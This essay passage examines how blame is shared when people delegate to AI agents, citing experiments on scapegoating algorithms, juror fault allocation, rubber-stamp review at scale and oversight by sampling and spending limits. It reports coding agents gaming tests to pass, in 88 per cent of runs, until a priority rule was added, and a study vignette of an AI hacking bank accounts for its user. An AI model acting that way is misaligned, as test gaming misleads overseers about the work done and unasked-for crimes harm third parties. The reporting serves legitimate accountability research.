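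In another version, A could leave the decision to a computerised die. If the die produced the unfair division, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 if she chose it herself. Using the die reduced her blame, but less than delegating to a person did, presumably because B, unlike the die, could have chosen to be fair. People might see an AI agent as similar to either one, depending on how they think of it.

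*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm. Each of 149 participants solved puzzles and then decided whether a stranger's pay should depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The algorithm was as accurate as the human participants. The stranger could then raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4. After a wrong answer, participants who had relied on the algorithm received about 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves. With a human delegate, the difference was about 10 cents and not statistically significant.

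This weakly supports the idea that machines make good scapegoats. The result for the algorithm barely reached statistical significance, and Feier and colleagues tested each difference separately without testing whether the algorithm protected people more than a human delegate did. Participants also did not exploit the leniency. They delegated to the algorithm in 56 per cent of cases and to a person in 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

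Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a worker more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI rather than a human. In four experiments, 1,801 participants considered a bank employee who worked on loan applications with either an AI or a colleague. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing indicated which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that the AI had less freedom to act.

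The two results may be compatible, since Feier's participants had given the task away, while the bank employee was still doing it together with the AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) suggests that it also matters how much the person specified. Its participants read about an AI that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money, they gave the user 49.7 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 73.7. When the user had also told the AI to hack the accounts, the user got 86.7 and the AI 47.4. Asking for a crime is worse than asking for money, but a principal who wants the crime and is careful not to mention it will look like someone who innocently asked only for money. Vague instructions can therefore make cheating easier on her conscience and also protect her from other people's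 judgment.

People don't always punish someone more when they judge her more responsible. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants considered people who followed selfish advice from an AI more responsible than people who followed such advice from a human, but they punished both equally. Studies that ask participants to rate responsibility may therefore get different results from studies that let them take money away, without either being wrong.

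### When the blame reaches the victim

The customer on the quay worries, more practically, that some of the blame could fall on her. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked for a new division.

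In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants each initially assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 per cent to the deployer, 35 per cent to the user and 15 per cent to the AI. The following table shows how they reassigned the AI's share, and how much a victim who lost $100,000 would recover if the law deducted her own share of the fault.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim can recover |
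|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Divided it in proportion to the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of that blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. By a stricter test that allows for proportional division, the victim's or user's share grew relative to the others' in 26 of 95 answers, although nobody had learned anything new about their conduct.

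Nguyen and colleagues suggest that deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care should each be liable for everything the victim is owed. This would help her if the jurors put much of the fault on a user with no money. She would still lose the $15,000 that the third participant took from her, because a court would first deduct her own share of the fault.

### Responsibility in name only

Employees can also be blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. As Feier and colleagues describe her account, people who work with machines may be blamed even for accidents outside their control. Suppose the travel firm's owner has a clerk approve 600 of the agent's bookings in an eight-hour day. The clerk has 48 seconds for each, which isn't enough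 to open three timetables. If a customer is stranded, the clerk may be blamed because his name is on the approval, even though the owner set the pace.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes this as a mismatch between the very low cost of one more AI decision and the time a person needs to examine it properly. As the number of decisions grows, a reviewer may keep the job title but lose any real chance to review. The article cites the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a system to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor gets through 3,000 claims an hour, which would take 250 doctors at five minutes per claim.

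*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) uses the term "imperfect delegation" for cases where public bodies give tasks to computer systems in ways that undermine human accountability. It identifies three forms: distributed responsibility, induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance. For example, several departments may each assume that another one has tested a system for assessing benefit claims. A caseworker may accept the system's recommendations because she has to justify every departure from them, or because she doesn't know enough about the system to doubt it. In each case an official still signs the decision, but the claimant can learn little from the signature about whether anyone considered her case.

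The article recommends openness towards the public or towards auditors within public organisations. An auditor can compare many decisions and may notice a pattern that no caseworker could see. Some of the 16 sets of guidelines on public-sector AI that the article analyses describe a kind of auditing, but the article calls for more clarity about auditors' rights and the purpose of their audits.

AI agents can also act before the person responsible has a chance to step in. Stanford Law School notes that people usually assign responsibility at identifiable decision points, and that an agent may pass through several without stopping. The travel firm's agent chooses a connection, decides that it has checked enough and pays, all within a few minutes. If the owner reads the record that evening, she can still warn the customer, but the agent has already bought the non-refundable ticket.

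Longer tasks will make full review harder. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If reviewing a 27-hour task takes a tenth as long as doing it, each review takes 2.7 hours. Someone who runs ten agents, each finishing one such task a day, then has 27 hours of reviewing a day, enough for more than three full-time reviewers. She can't skip the reviews, because about half of the attempts at that length fail. METR also estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the tasks would be about ten times as long, and reviewing one would take 27 hours.

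### Answering for work that nobody has read in full

Long before AI, managers answered for work they hadn't read. The head of a large travel company doesn't inspect every booking, and nobody thinks this makes her responsibility meaningless. She hires carefully, limits what each clerk can spend, checks a sample of the work and requires receipts. The owner of an AI agent can do much the same.

Sampling finds common faults without much reading. If an agent skips a check in 2 per cent of bookings, independently each time, a random sample of 100 has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one skipped check. Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If only one booking in a batch of 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 100 has a one in ten chance of including it. Limits on permissions are better suited to rare but expensive mistakes, because a £600 spending cap applies even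 to mistakes nobody foresaw. Checkable outputs, such as a saved page that lists the ferry, save the most time, because a program can reject any booking without one. METR's longest tasks also have checkable answers, so a reviewer of similar work might need far less than a tenth of the time.

The experiments described above did not test sampling or limits on permissions, so the case for these measures rests mostly on experience with people and on this kind of arithmetic. The evidence for clear instructions is better. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents had to write a program to a specification, and their work would be accepted when it passed all the tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Five models cheated to pass that test, in 88 per cent of their runs overall. When the researchers added one sentence stating which goal came first, no model cheated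 in 280 runs, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

The travel firm's owner could add a similar sentence: "If you cannot check a timetable in time, do not pay, and tell me." This takes almost no effort to write, though she will lose some bookings. An owner who benefits from not knowing how her agent meets its targets will prefer to leave it out. Making her liable for her customers' losses gives her a financial reason to include it, but only if the customers can find out what went wrong.

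A manager who checks only a sample of the work relies on her staff to notice problems in the rest, and sometimes to refuse an order. Human agents in the die-roll experiment refused most of the fully dishonest requests, even though refusing cost them money. An owner who replaces such people with an AI agent that nearly always obeys needs stronger checks than that manager does, including checks on herself.

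Stanford Law School proposes asking which of an organisation's means of accountability would grow with use if it used its AI system a hundred times as much. Suppose the travel firm went from 20 bookings a day to 2,000. The program that blocks payment without a saved timetable could handle the increase, but a clerk who reads every record could not keep up, nor could an owner who personally answers every stranded customer's call. The firm would need more people with the authority to book a hotel, and it would have to make the agent pause before payments it can't reverse.

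Köbis and colleagues want developers to avoid controls that make it easy for people who delegate to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. They also want people to keep the option of doing the work themselves, which 74 per cent of their participants said they would prefer in future. They note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An owner can deny having hinted that a clerk should mislead customers, but a written instruction to maximise revenue at any cost is harder to explain away. The execution record should therefore include the owner's instructions as well as the agent's actions, and she should not be able to delete them.
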